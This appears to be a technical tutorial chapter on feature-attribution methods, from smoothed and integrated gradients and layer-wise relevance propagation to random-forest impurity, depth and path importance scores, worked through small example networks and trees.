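Averaging over a dataset helps if some of the cases lie where the output is still changing. In a classifier with a sigmoid output, however, those cases can dominate the ranking. The slope of the final sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Squaring the slopes makes one case at 0.5 count as much as about 640 cases at 0.99 that have the same slopes before the sigmoid. Using the slopes of the weighted sum that enters the final sigmoid avoids this problem, but not saturation in the hidden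 layers.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy for fluctuating slopes is to add random noise to a case many times and average the results:

smoothed slope = (1/n) · Σ s_i(x + noise)

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well for images, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

At (0.3, 0.8) in the example network, just outside the triangle, the slopes are 0 and 2. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs, about 38% of the copies fall where the second unit is off. The smoothed slopes are 1.1 for x1 and 1.6 for x2, which better describe the area around this case. At (1, 1), however, x1 still scores zero, because the flat region is so wide that noise of this size moves almost no copies near the triangle.

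Smilkov and colleagues judged the method by eye, on 200 images, because they had no correct answer to compare with. A cleaner picture isn't necessarily more accurate, and they accepted that the noisy original might reflect how the network works. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups the method with others that explain a smoothed version of the network. Some of the copies may also have values outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains after smoothing to such copies.

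### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for saturation is to add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ s_i(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

In practice, a computer averages the slopes at evenly spaced points. In tests, 20 to 300 points usually gave an answer within 5%, although a translation network needed up to 1,000.

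In the one-unit example, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Any two networks that compute the same function also have the same scores, which was not true of Garson's shares.

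At (1, 1) in the example network, with baseline (0, 0), the line runs along the diagonal. On this line 3x1 is never less than x2, so the slopes, and therefore the scores, are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. The scores add up correctly, but the method does not correct for the saturation of x1, because the line never enters the triangle. With baseline (0, 1), x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0, which reverses the ranking.

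The score for x2 is zero because its value is the same in the baseline and the case, which makes the factor in front of the integral zero. If we use an average patient as the baseline, age scores zero for every patient of average age, however strongly the prediction depends on it. The same happens to dark pixels when the baseline is a black image, the usual choice for image networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms that a good explanation should satisfy, and argued that these single out the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. These proofs take the baseline as given, so they don't help anyone choose one.

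### Recent tests of the repairs

Most tests use image classifiers. A common one deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on nine measures, using three datasets and two types of network. They tested whether integrated gradients improves when a second network, trained to generate images, replaces the straight path with a curved one.

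The curved paths did not consistently help. Straightening them while keeping the same endpoints left the scores as good or better. The best method overall averaged over straight lines from several random-noise baselines, and came first on seven measures and second on the other two. Kavak and Wachinger proposed this method, but their step-by-step comparison is good evidence that earlier gains came from the baselines. With fixed endpoints, the path can only change how a fixed total of credit is divided among the inputs, and it has no effect if the inputs don't interact.

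Averaging over baselines also helps in the example network. With baselines spread evenly over the square, the scores at (1, 1) are about 0.06 for x1 and 0.99 for x2. Some of the lines now start inside the triangle, so x1 gets a little credit.

Other paths may still be useful. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its variant matched or beat existing methods on three image datasets and three networks. Methods that don't rely on plain slopes are also competitive. In the deletion test in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image, produced the steepest early falls. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a modified form of layer-wise relevance propagation was better than every other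 method tested at locating objects with one type of image network.

These tests can't settle which scores are right. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a network's confidence may fall after deletion because it wasn't trained on such damaged images. Deletion tests also depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this as the reason why methods with very different scores had heavily overlapping results on six networks. Some researchers instead check whether the scores add up to the change in output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method with completeness passes automatically. All of this evidence concerns single images with thousands of pixels, so it is little help in judging whether the repairs would improve a global ranking of 20 clinical or ecological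 variables.

### Zero slopes in a forest

A forest's output is made of flat steps, so its slope is zero at almost every case. The mean, standard deviation and mean square of the slope are therefore zero for every input, whether the input has a large effect or none. Smoothing the slopes by averaging them doesn't help, because the average is also zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero for every input, even when the forest's output differs between the baseline and the case. Completeness fails because its proof requires a continuous function.

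The obvious substitute is a finite difference, which moves the input by a step h that is large enough to cross some cuts:

(f(x1 + h, x2) − f(x1, x2)) / h

This produces numbers, but the mean square depends on the step. Suppose a tree has one cut, at x1 = 0.5, where its output jumps from 0 to 1, and the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a small step of h, a fraction h of the cases cross the cut, and each has a difference of 1/h. The mean is h × 1/h = 1 for any small step, but the mean square is h × 1/h² = 1/h, which is 10 for a step of 0.1, 100 for a step of 0.01, and grows without limit as the step shrinks.

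The ranking can be misleading even if every input has the same step. If one input raises the output by 1 in a single jump and another raises it by 1 in ten equal jumps, their total effects are the same, but for small steps the first has a mean square difference ten times as large. Averaging the absolute differences would rank them equal, but it would also add up the tiny jumps up and down that a forest picks up from noise in its training data, so a moderately large step is safer.

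### Crediting the jumps

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, took another approach, which keeps the straight line and counts the jumps along it. They worked at ZestFinance, a company interested in explaining lending decisions, and wanted a method for ensembles that combine trees with neural networks. Their procedure compares two cases:

1. Draw a straight line from one case to the other, and find every point where it crosses a cut in one of the trees.
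2. At each crossing, measure the jump in the output and credit all of it to the input that the cut is on.
3. Between crossings, apply ordinary integrated gradients. For a forest on its own, this part is zero.
4. Add up each input's credit.

If the line crosses cuts on several inputs at the same point, the method divides the jump among those inputs using the same weights as the Shapley value. Merrill and colleagues found that this typically happened at no more than a few crossings in a thousand. The credits again add up to the difference between the two outputs.

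Suppose a tree outputs 0 when x2 is below 0.5. Otherwise, it outputs 1 if x1 is below 0.2 and 2 if not. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), we cross the cut on x1 first, while x2 is still too low for it to matter. The output then jumps from 0 to 2 at the cut on x2, so x1 gets a credit of 0 and x2 gets 2, the same as for the example network. Starting from (0, 0.3) gives the same result. But from (0, 0.4) we cross the cut on x2 first, and each input gets 1. Moving the baseline by 0.1 shifts half the credit from x2 to x1, though the output is 0 at all three starting points. A forest would soften this effect, because its trees have cuts in different places.

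Merrill and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies their axioms, and say that it involves no arbitrary choices. But the user must still choose the two cases, and the tree above shows how much that choice can matter. A lender may have a natural choice, such as a rejected applicant and an approved one.

They also applied the method to a network and a forest trained on the same data to predict the type of tree cover. This avoids the problem in the loan default study, where the network and the forest had different protocols. The forest's top input was elevation, and the network's was distance to the nearest fire points. Elevation is missing from the network's top 15 inputs in one table, but in another table for the same network it comes second, with a score of 0.755 relative to the top input. The first table has both positive and negative scores, and the second has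 only positive ones. Elevation may have raised the output in some cases and lowered it in others, so that its effects largely cancelled out in the first table.

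## Passing the output back through the layers

Derivatives measure how the output would change if an input changed. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead takes the output for one case and divides it among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers, where every pixel is an input. The procedure is:

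1. Run the network on the case and record the output a_j of every unit, treating the inputs as the lowest layer.
2. Give the output unit a relevance equal to the network's output.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum.
4. Add up what each unit in the lower layer receives, and repeat step 3 until the relevance reaches the inputs.

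If w_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k, the basic rule is

R_j = Σ_k R_k · (a_j · w_jk) / Σ_i (a_i · w_ik)

The shares that leave a unit add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance. Constants in the weighted sums would absorb part of the total, but the example network has none. Unlike Garson's formula, the basic rule uses the signs of the weights and the values in the case.

At (1, 1), the hidden units of the example network output 4 and 2, and the network outputs 4 − 2 = 2. The units contribute 4 and −2 to the output, so these are their relevances. The first unit's sum consists of 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes 3 to x1 and 1 to x2. The second unit's sum consists of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, so its relevance of −2 is split into −3 for x1 and 1 for x2.

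The positive rule leaves out all negative contributions. The first hidden unit then receives the whole output and passes three quarters of it to x1 and one quarter to x2.

| Relevance at (1, 1) | Basic rule | Positive rule |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 4 | 2 |
| Second hidden unit | −2 | 0 |
| x1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 2, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. The positive rule gives the same 75% and 25% as Garson's formula because, like the formula, it doesn't account for the cancellation through the second unit.

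Keeping the total constant isn't enough to identify a good explanation. Bach and colleagues knew this, and defined relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. Their example of a poor rule divides a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Every input then gets relevance with the same sign as the output, even if its contribution had the opposite sign.

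Samek and colleagues show that for ReLU networks without constants, the basic rule gives exactly the slope times the input. In these networks it also equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. It therefore has the problems of slopes in deep networks, including noise and saturation. It is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 and −2.9, dividing each by their sum of 0.1 gives shares of 30 and −29. The epsilon rule limits this instability by adding a small number to the denominator.

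The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ. It equals the basic rule when γ is 0 and approaches the positive rule as γ grows. In the example network, γ = 1 gives scores of 1.2 and 0.8 at (1, 1). The ranking switches at a γ of about 0.55, so the user's choice of γ determines which input ranks first.

Such rules are attractive because they reduce noise with only one backward pass. On VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations a second with relevance propagation and about six with a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

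### Deep Taylor decomposition

With so many possible rules, users need a reason to prefer one. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) proposed to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i s_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

If f(x̃) = 0, x̃ is called a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the whole output among the inputs. But a suitable root point is hard to find for a deep network, so deep Taylor decomposition expands one unit at a time.

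For a ReLU unit that is on, we start at the case and move in some direction v until the unit's weighted sum reaches zero. Input i then receives this share of the unit's relevance:

w_i · v_i / Σ_k w_k · v_k

The rule depends on the direction in which the input is moved. The first hidden unit of the example network has weights of 3 and 1. Moving from (1, 1) straight towards the origin gives the basic rule's shares of 3/4 and 1/4, while taking the shortest route to the unit's boundary gives 9/10 and 1/10. The positive rule moves only the inputs with positive weights. For the second hidden unit, which has weights of 3 and −1, it therefore lowers x1 from 1 to 1/3 and gives x1 all of the unit's relevance.

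This works for one layer because each hidden unit's relevance is a simple function of the inputs. In a deep network, a unit's relevance also depends on all the layers above it. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes this relevance equals the unit's output times a positive constant. The constant cancels out of the shares, so the same rules can apply at every layer.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the factor can't be constant for all inputs. In the example network, the first hidden unit receives the network's whole output under the positive rule. This amount is half of the unit's own output at (1, 1) but equal to it at (0.1, 0.6).

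The factor could be constant within a single linear region, but that requires the root point to lie in the same region as the case, which no rule ensures. Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 random inputs on a small, untrained three-layer network. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 39% of the root points had the same slopes as the case.

Sixt and Landgraf also proved that if the root points stay fixed while the case moves within a linear region, the calculation reduces to the slope times the distance from the root point, although the method was meant to be more stable than the slope. They showed that if the root points move with the case, that movement affects the scores, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore gives no reason to trust the positive rule over another. However, their test on a random network doesn't show how well the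 rule works in practice.

### Why later layers stop mattering

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced a more practical defect of the positive rule to matrix multiplication. We can write each layer's shares as a matrix in which each column shows how one unit divides its relevance among the units below. Under the positive rule, no entry is negative and each column sums to 1. To explain a class, we multiply these matrices and take the column for that class.

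Suppose a network has two inputs, two classes and two units in every layer. In each layer, one unit divides its relevance 0.7 to 0.3 and the other 0.4 to 0.6, so the matrix is

Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying Z by itself gives these explanations:

| Layers of weights | Class A: x1, x2 | Class B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
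| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

With one layer, x1 ranks first for class A and x2 for class B. With two or more layers, x1 ranks first for both, and each further layer multiplies the difference between the columns by 0.3. With five layers, the share of x1 stays between 0.567 and 0.575 whatever the top layer's shares are.

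The same thing happens in real networks, where each layer has a different matrix. Each multiplication takes weighted averages of the existing columns, which brings them closer together. Sixt and colleagues proved that the columns converge to a single pattern if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is all zeros and every two units draw on at least one common unit in the layer below. The extended Garson algorithm had the same weakness.

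Negative entries can prevent the convergence. The columns of [2 −1; −1 2] also each add up to 1, but after three layers with this matrix they become (14, −13) and (−13, 14). The two classes keep distinct explanations, but the scores in each are large and almost cancel.

Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks for convergence. They replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random numbers, passed these down to the inputs, and compared the results from different random starts. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with skip connections, most of the modified rules produced nearly identical patterns, with a similarity of at least 0.99 out of 1. With the positive rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost the same.

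The basic rule didn't converge. Neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the case with a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their explanation.

A common remedy applies the basic rule in the last layers and a mostly positive rule below them. On VGG-16, this made the explanation respond to changes in the upper layers, but mainly by strengthening or weakening whole areas of the image. The fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem.

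A shallow network has too few layers for much convergence, but the positive rule can still divide the output in the same proportions after a weight changes. If we change the second hidden unit's output weight in the example network from −1 to −0.5, the output at (1, 1) rises from 2 to 3, and the basic rule gives each input 1.5. The positive rule still divides the output 75% to 25% between the inputs.

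### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and checked whether the explanation changed. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

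Plain slopes changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero as it passes them back through the layers, seemed unaffected by randomised weights. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but in their own tests, changes to the later layers still did not affect guided backpropagation.

The results for the slope times the input were mixed. After randomisation, a bird was still visible in the explanation, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The method multiplies the slopes by the image, so even random slopes would leave a recognisable outline. Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance propagation directly, but Sixt and colleagues did and found that the positive rule failed.

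Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that a larger change in the explanation doesn't mean a better method. Five of the six authors had also helped to introduce relevance propagation. They made two main objections:

- An explanation made of random noise changes completely when the weights change, so it gets an excellent score. The test therefore favours methods with noisy slopes.
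- Randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. Units with large outputs in the lower layers will probably still dominate. For two equally large groups of units whose outputs differ by a factor of ten, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Skip connections also carry signals past the randomised layers.

They also compared the methods by blurring the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 images. On this test, guided backpropagation and several relevance rules clearly did better than plain slopes, slope times input and integrated gradients. They concluded that randomisation should be used only as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank methods.

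Whether a method passes the sanity checks can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both plain slopes and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

These are good objections to ranking methods by how much their explanations change, but they don't justify the positive rule, because its main failure appears without any randomisation. Sixt and Landgraf showed this with a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Arras and colleagues had found that the positive rule highlighted the right objects in this task, and suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 explanations. The highlighted area changed when the question changed, but it didn't visibly change when they explained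 a wrong answer instead.

The positive rule can therefore find the relevant object without showing why the network chose one answer over another. This also helps explain why the rule does well in blurring tests, because most photographs in those tests show a single main object.

More recent work hasn't overturned this finding. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) again describes explanations that barely change when the network's weights change. It proposes reading them as showing which information the network used, rather than as scores for the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists failure in these tests as a typical fault of methods that modify the backward pass, and gives guided backpropagation as an example.

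### Rules for transformers

Most recent work on relevance propagation concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Its attention layers give each token a weighted average of values from other tokens. Both the values and the weights depend on the input, so the network multiplies two varying quantities.

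Multiplying the slope by the input no longer keeps the total constant when an attention weight is multiplied by a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2, but the slope times the input gives 2 to each, for a total of 4. *Playing the Network Backward* identifies a second problem in layer normalisation, which rescales each token's features by their own mean and variance.

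The two main solutions are conservative propagation and AttnLRP. Conservative propagation treats the attention weights and the normalisation as fixed and passes all relevance through the values, so none goes through the attention weights (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025). It therefore gives no credit to a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the attention weights to the calculations that produced them.

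Researchers now use these rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score tokens in models that handle both text and images. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute relevance of each input over many cases to get a global score, as a quick substitute for the mean squared slope.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes the method easier to apply to new types of network by passing relevance back through the record of operations that software already keeps for calculating derivatives. This doesn't determine how to divide the relevance of a product or which value of γ to use.

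### A forest as a network with two hidden layers

A forest has no layers for relevance to pass through, but we can give it some. Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, show how to rewrite any regression tree exactly as a network with two hidden layers:

1. The first hidden layer has one unit for each cut. For a cut on input j at the threshold t, the unit calculates x_j − t, and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more and −1 otherwise.
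2. The second hidden layer has one unit for each cell. It takes the outputs of the cuts on the path to that cell, with a weight of 1 where the path goes right and −1 where it goes left. Its constant is 1/2 minus the number of cuts on the path. The sum is 1/2 if the case is in the cell and negative otherwise, so the unit outputs 1 for the correct cell and −1 for all others.
3. The output unit gives each cell a weight of half its average answer, and adds a constant equal to half the sum of all the averages. The terms for the other cells then cancel, leaving the average of the correct cell.

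A forest is the average of many such networks. The slope of its output is still zero almost everywhere, but relevance propagation needs only weights and outputs. Bach and colleagues pointed out that it works even for units whose output jumps.

We can apply this to the tree from the previous section, which outputs 0 when x2 is below 0.5. Otherwise, it outputs 1 if x1 is below 0.2 and 2 if not. At (1, 1) the output is 2. The positive rule, leaving out the constants, assigns all of this output to the correct cell's unit. Both cuts on the path contribute 1 to that unit, so each gets half of the output, and x1 and x2 score 1 each.

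The same happens in any tree whose cells have positive averages. The positive rule would give every cut on the path equal credit, because each contributes exactly 1. If three of the ten cuts on a path are on age, age gets 30% of the prediction, however much those cuts changed it. Generalized integrated gradients, which credits the jumps instead, gave scores of 0 and 2 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

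The basic rule does no better. With the constants included, it assigns about 2.1 to x1, about 4.7 to x2 and −4.75 to the constants at (1, 1). If x2 falls to 0.51, the prediction doesn't change, but the score of x2 jumps to 119 because the rule divides by the cut's weighted sum, which is then only 0.51 − 0.5 = 0.01.

We can pass the output back through a forest rewritten as a network, but the scores also depend on how we rewrite it. For example, we can make the cuts output 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, and adjust the other weights and constants so that the predictions stay exactly the same. At (0.1, 0.6), where the tree outputs 1, the positive rule gives each input 0.5 in the original version. In the new version x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, because the cut on x1 now outputs 0 and contributes nothing.

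Biau and colleagues instead wanted better predictions. They replaced the jumps with steep, smooth curves so they could train the network further. This also makes slopes available, but the retrained network is no longer the original forest.

Another approach is to train an ordinary network to imitate the forest. In *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sung, Silovsky and colleagues (2026) tried 600 network designs on each of 100 classification tasks. The best network was at least as accurate as the forest on 55% of the tasks, and 2.66% worse on average. Two equally accurate models can still disagree on individual cases, so an explanation of the network might not hold for the forest.

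## Scoring the splits in a random forest

We can rank a forest's inputs without turning it into a network by adding up how much the splits on each input reduce the mixing of classes or the variance of the answers. The computer already calculates these reductions to choose each split, so it only needs to record them as the forest grows. Unlike Garson's and Olden's scores, these totals depend on the training cases that reached each split.

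### Impurity importance

When the answer is a class, the usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions. It is 0 if every case in a cell belongs to the same class, and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. For numerical answers, the variance takes its place. A split's reduction is the impurity of the original cell minus the average impurity of the two new cells, weighted by their numbers of cases. The impurity importance of input j in one tree is

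I_j = Σ (n_t / n) · (reduction in impurity at split t)

where the sum covers every split on input j, n_t is the number of cases that reach split t, and n is the number of cases in the tree's sample. The forest's score is the average over its trees.

Suppose a tree starts with 100 patients, 50 ill and 50 healthy, so the impurity is 0.5.

1. A split on x2 divides them into one group with 40 ill and 10 healthy, and another with 10 ill and 40 healthy. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the reduction is 0.18. All the patients reach this split, so x2 scores 0.18.
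2. A split on x1 divides the first group into 30 ill and 0 healthy, and 10 ill and 10 healthy. These groups have impurities of 0 and 0.5, with a weighted average of 0.2. The reduction is 0.32 − 0.2 = 0.12, but only half of the patients reach this split, so x1 scores 0.06.

The scores add up to 0.24, which is the drop in the tree's average impurity from 0.5 to 0.26. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) showed that, for numerical answers, a tree's scores add up to the variance of the training answers minus the tree's remaining squared error. Impurity importance therefore divides the tree's fit to its training data among the inputs.

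A split uses only the order of an input's values, so the scores don't depend on units or scaling. The extreme range of property income in the loan default study would not have affected them. But the scores have no sign, so they don't show whether x2 raises or lowers the risk of illness.

### Scores from an input's position

Two other scores use only the position of the splits. Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection for Survival Data*, wanted a score that didn't depend on prediction error, because statisticians disagree about how to measure it for survival predictions. Their score, minimal depth, is the number of levels between the top of a tree and the first split on an input, averaged over the trees. In the tree above, it is 0 for x2 and 1 for x1. Lower values suggest greater importance, because splits near the top affect more cases.

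To separate important inputs from weak ones, they worked out where a weak input would appear by chance. If there are p inputs, a weak one wins any given split with a probability of about 1/p. A full tree has 2^d splits at depth d and 2^d − 1 above it, so

P(minimal depth = d) ≈ (1 − 1/p)^(2^d − 1) · [1 − (1 − 1/p)^(2^d)]

The first factor is the chance that no earlier split used the input, and the second is the chance that at least one split at depth d did. The threshold is the mean of this distribution, and inputs with an average depth below it count as important. For a tree with ten levels, the threshold is about 7 with 500 inputs and about 9 with 10,000. With so many inputs, a weak one often doesn't appear in the tree, and the threshold approaches the tree's full depth. Ishwaran and colleagues call this a "ceiling effect", and it makes the method unreliable for genetic data with thousands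 of genes and few patients.

Epifanio (2017), in *Intervention in prediction measure*, scores the inputs for one case at a time:

1. Send the case down every tree, and record the input used at each split on its path.
2. For each tree, calculate the percentage of these splits that used each input.
3. Average the percentages over the trees. For a training case, include only the trees whose samples did not contain it.

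A patient in either of the groups created by the split on x1 passes one split on x2 and one on x1, so each input scores 50%. A patient in the other half of the tree passes only the split on x2, so x2 scores 100%. The average over all 100 patients is 75% for x2 and 25% for x1. Impurity importance happens to give the same shares here, but the two methods usually differ, because the path measure counts a split that hardly changes the prediction as much as one that reverses it. The positive rule of relevance propagation had the same weakness when we applied it to a tree rewritten as a network.

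The path measure gives both local and global explanations, and it works for a new case whose answer nobody knows yet. But it rarely gives an irrelevant input a score near zero. In one of Epifanio's simulations, the only relevant input among the five had an average score of 31%, and each of the others got between 16% and 18%.

### Inputs with many possible split points

All three scores depend on which input is chosen for each split, and the choice favours inputs with more possible splits, because each extra possibility is another chance to find a good split by luck. A binary input can divide a cell in only one way. An input with four unordered categories can do so in seven ways and one with 20 in 524,287, while a continuous input can be split between any two neighbouring values.

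Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with one continuous input and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no input was related to the answer, all five should have had the same impurity importance on average, but over 1,000 runs it was much higher for the continuous input and the inputs with many categories. Strobl and colleagues then made the binary input strongly relevant, so that the chance of belonging to one class was 30% for one value and 70% for the other. Its impurity importance rose only slightly, not enough to identify it as the relevant input.

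They found a second cause in how a forest samples its cases. Drawing with replacement leaves out some cases and repeats others, which exaggerates chance associations between an input and the answer, especially for inputs with more categories.

Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, worked out how large the bias is in a simple model:

Y = X + Z + ε

Here X is continuous, Z is binary, and ε is random noise. All three are independent and have a variance of 1. X and Z are equally important, but with enough data, fully grown trees give X a score of 2 and Z a score of 1. After a split on Z, each resulting cell contains only one value of Z, so Z can't be used there again. All the remaining splits are on X, so X gets credit for fitting the noise as well as for its own effect.

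### Noise near the leaves

Small cells make this worse. Suppose a cell contains two cases from different classes. Any input on which they differ separates them perfectly, even if it is unrelated to their class. A continuous input always separates them, but a binary input with equally common values does so only half the time.

Such splits are common in deep trees. If a balanced tree divides 1,024 cases until each is in its own leaf, half of its splits separate two cases. Each of these splits has a weight of 2/1,024, but together they cover all the cases, so the bottom level of splits has the same total weight as the first split.

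Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved an upper limit on the expected total score of the irrelevant inputs in a tree:

C · d · log(np) / m

where C is a constant, d is the maximum depth, n is the number of cases, p is the number of inputs, and m is the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf. Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit unless the leaves get larger too. The proof assumes that the irrelevant inputs are independent of each other and of the relevant ones. Li and colleagues also simulated 200 cases with five inputs, of which only a binary one was relevant. As they raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, the scores of the four irrelevant inputs fell sharply.

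We always know which input a tree's split used, at any depth, but a deep split depends on very few cases. We can therefore reduce the bias by growing shallower trees or scoring only the upper splits. Depth causes a different problem in a neural network, where it is hard to trace the output back through the layers to the inputs. We can't simply ignore some of the layers, because every prediction passes through all of them.

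Deep trees also harm the scores more than they harm the predictions. Averaging the trees' predictions partly cancels their random errors. But a split can never increase the average impurity of its training cases, so reductions that occur by chance add up in the scores instead of canceling.

### The number of inputs tried at each split

If a relevant input isn't among the few that a forest tries at a split, the forest may split on a correlated input instead. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) identified this preference for correlated inputs as one reason why those inputs' importance scores are too high.

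Epifanio tested the effect with 12 inputs, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. One of these four had no effect on the answer, and two had strong effects. Two uncorrelated inputs had equally strong effects. With three candidate inputs at each split, every score except minimal depth ranked the irrelevant correlated input above the two strong uncorrelated ones. With all 12 as candidates, the rankings were closer to the truth, but the irrelevant input still ranked too high.

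Trying more inputs can cause other errors. Vannucci, Siciliano and Saltelli (2024), in *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests*, note that one input may never appear in a tree because another always gives a slightly better split. If we removed the better input, the other might replace it and produce an equally accurate tree. The classical remedy for single trees is to find a surrogate split, the split on another input that best reproduces the chosen one, and give that input credit too.

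Trees can also choose binary inputs less often, because they are compared with every continuous input at every split. Epifanio repeated Strobl and colleagues' simulation on 100 datasets, using a selection method based on minimal depth. With two inputs tried at each split, the method left out the only relevant input in 20 datasets and kept all five inputs in the other 80. With all five tried, it left out the relevant input in 74. No single setting is therefore best for both correlated inputs and inputs of mixed types.

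### Correcting the scores

At each split, a conditional inference forest first tests every input for an association with the answer and chooses the input with the strongest evidence. The test accounts for the number of categories, so an input no longer gains from having more possible split points. Strobl and colleagues recommend combining these forests with sampling without replacement.

They measured the gain with permutation importance, because these forests don't use Gini impurity. When the relevant binary input had a moderate effect, with class probabilities of 40% and 60%, it ranked first in 41% of runs with an ordinary forest and 73% with a conditional one. The predictions improved too. With the stronger effect, the error rate fell from 40% to 34%, compared with a best possible rate of 30%.

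On the same design with a moderate effect, Epifanio's path measure ranked the relevant input first in 69% of datasets when applied to conditional forests, compared with 54% for permutation importance. The lower figure for permutation importance suggests that the size of the gain depends on the settings. In ordinary forests, the path measure, minimal depth and impurity importance all ranked the relevant input last in most datasets, so the path measure's success depended heavily on the type of forest.

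Li and colleagues corrected the score without changing the forest. Each split moves the prediction for a case from the average of the original cell to the average of a new one, and we can credit this change to the input on which the tree split. They proved that impurity importance, measured by variance, equals this credited change times the answer, averaged over the training cases.

We can check this on the tree of 100 patients, coding ill as 1 and healthy as 0. The split on x1 moves the prediction from 0.8 to 1 for 30 patients, all ill, and from 0.8 to 0.5 for 20 patients, 10 of them ill. The average is (30 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.3)/100 = 0.03. This is half the earlier score of 0.06, because the variance of a 0-or-1 answer is half its Gini impurity.

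The corrected score takes the same average over out-of-bag cases, the ones that were not in the tree's sample. Suppose x1 is irrelevant and separated the training patients so well only by luck. Among 100 new patients, we would expect 80% to be ill on each side of the split, or 24 out of 30 and 16 out of 20. The average is now (24 × 0.2 − 16 × 0.3)/100 = 0, so x1 gets no credit.

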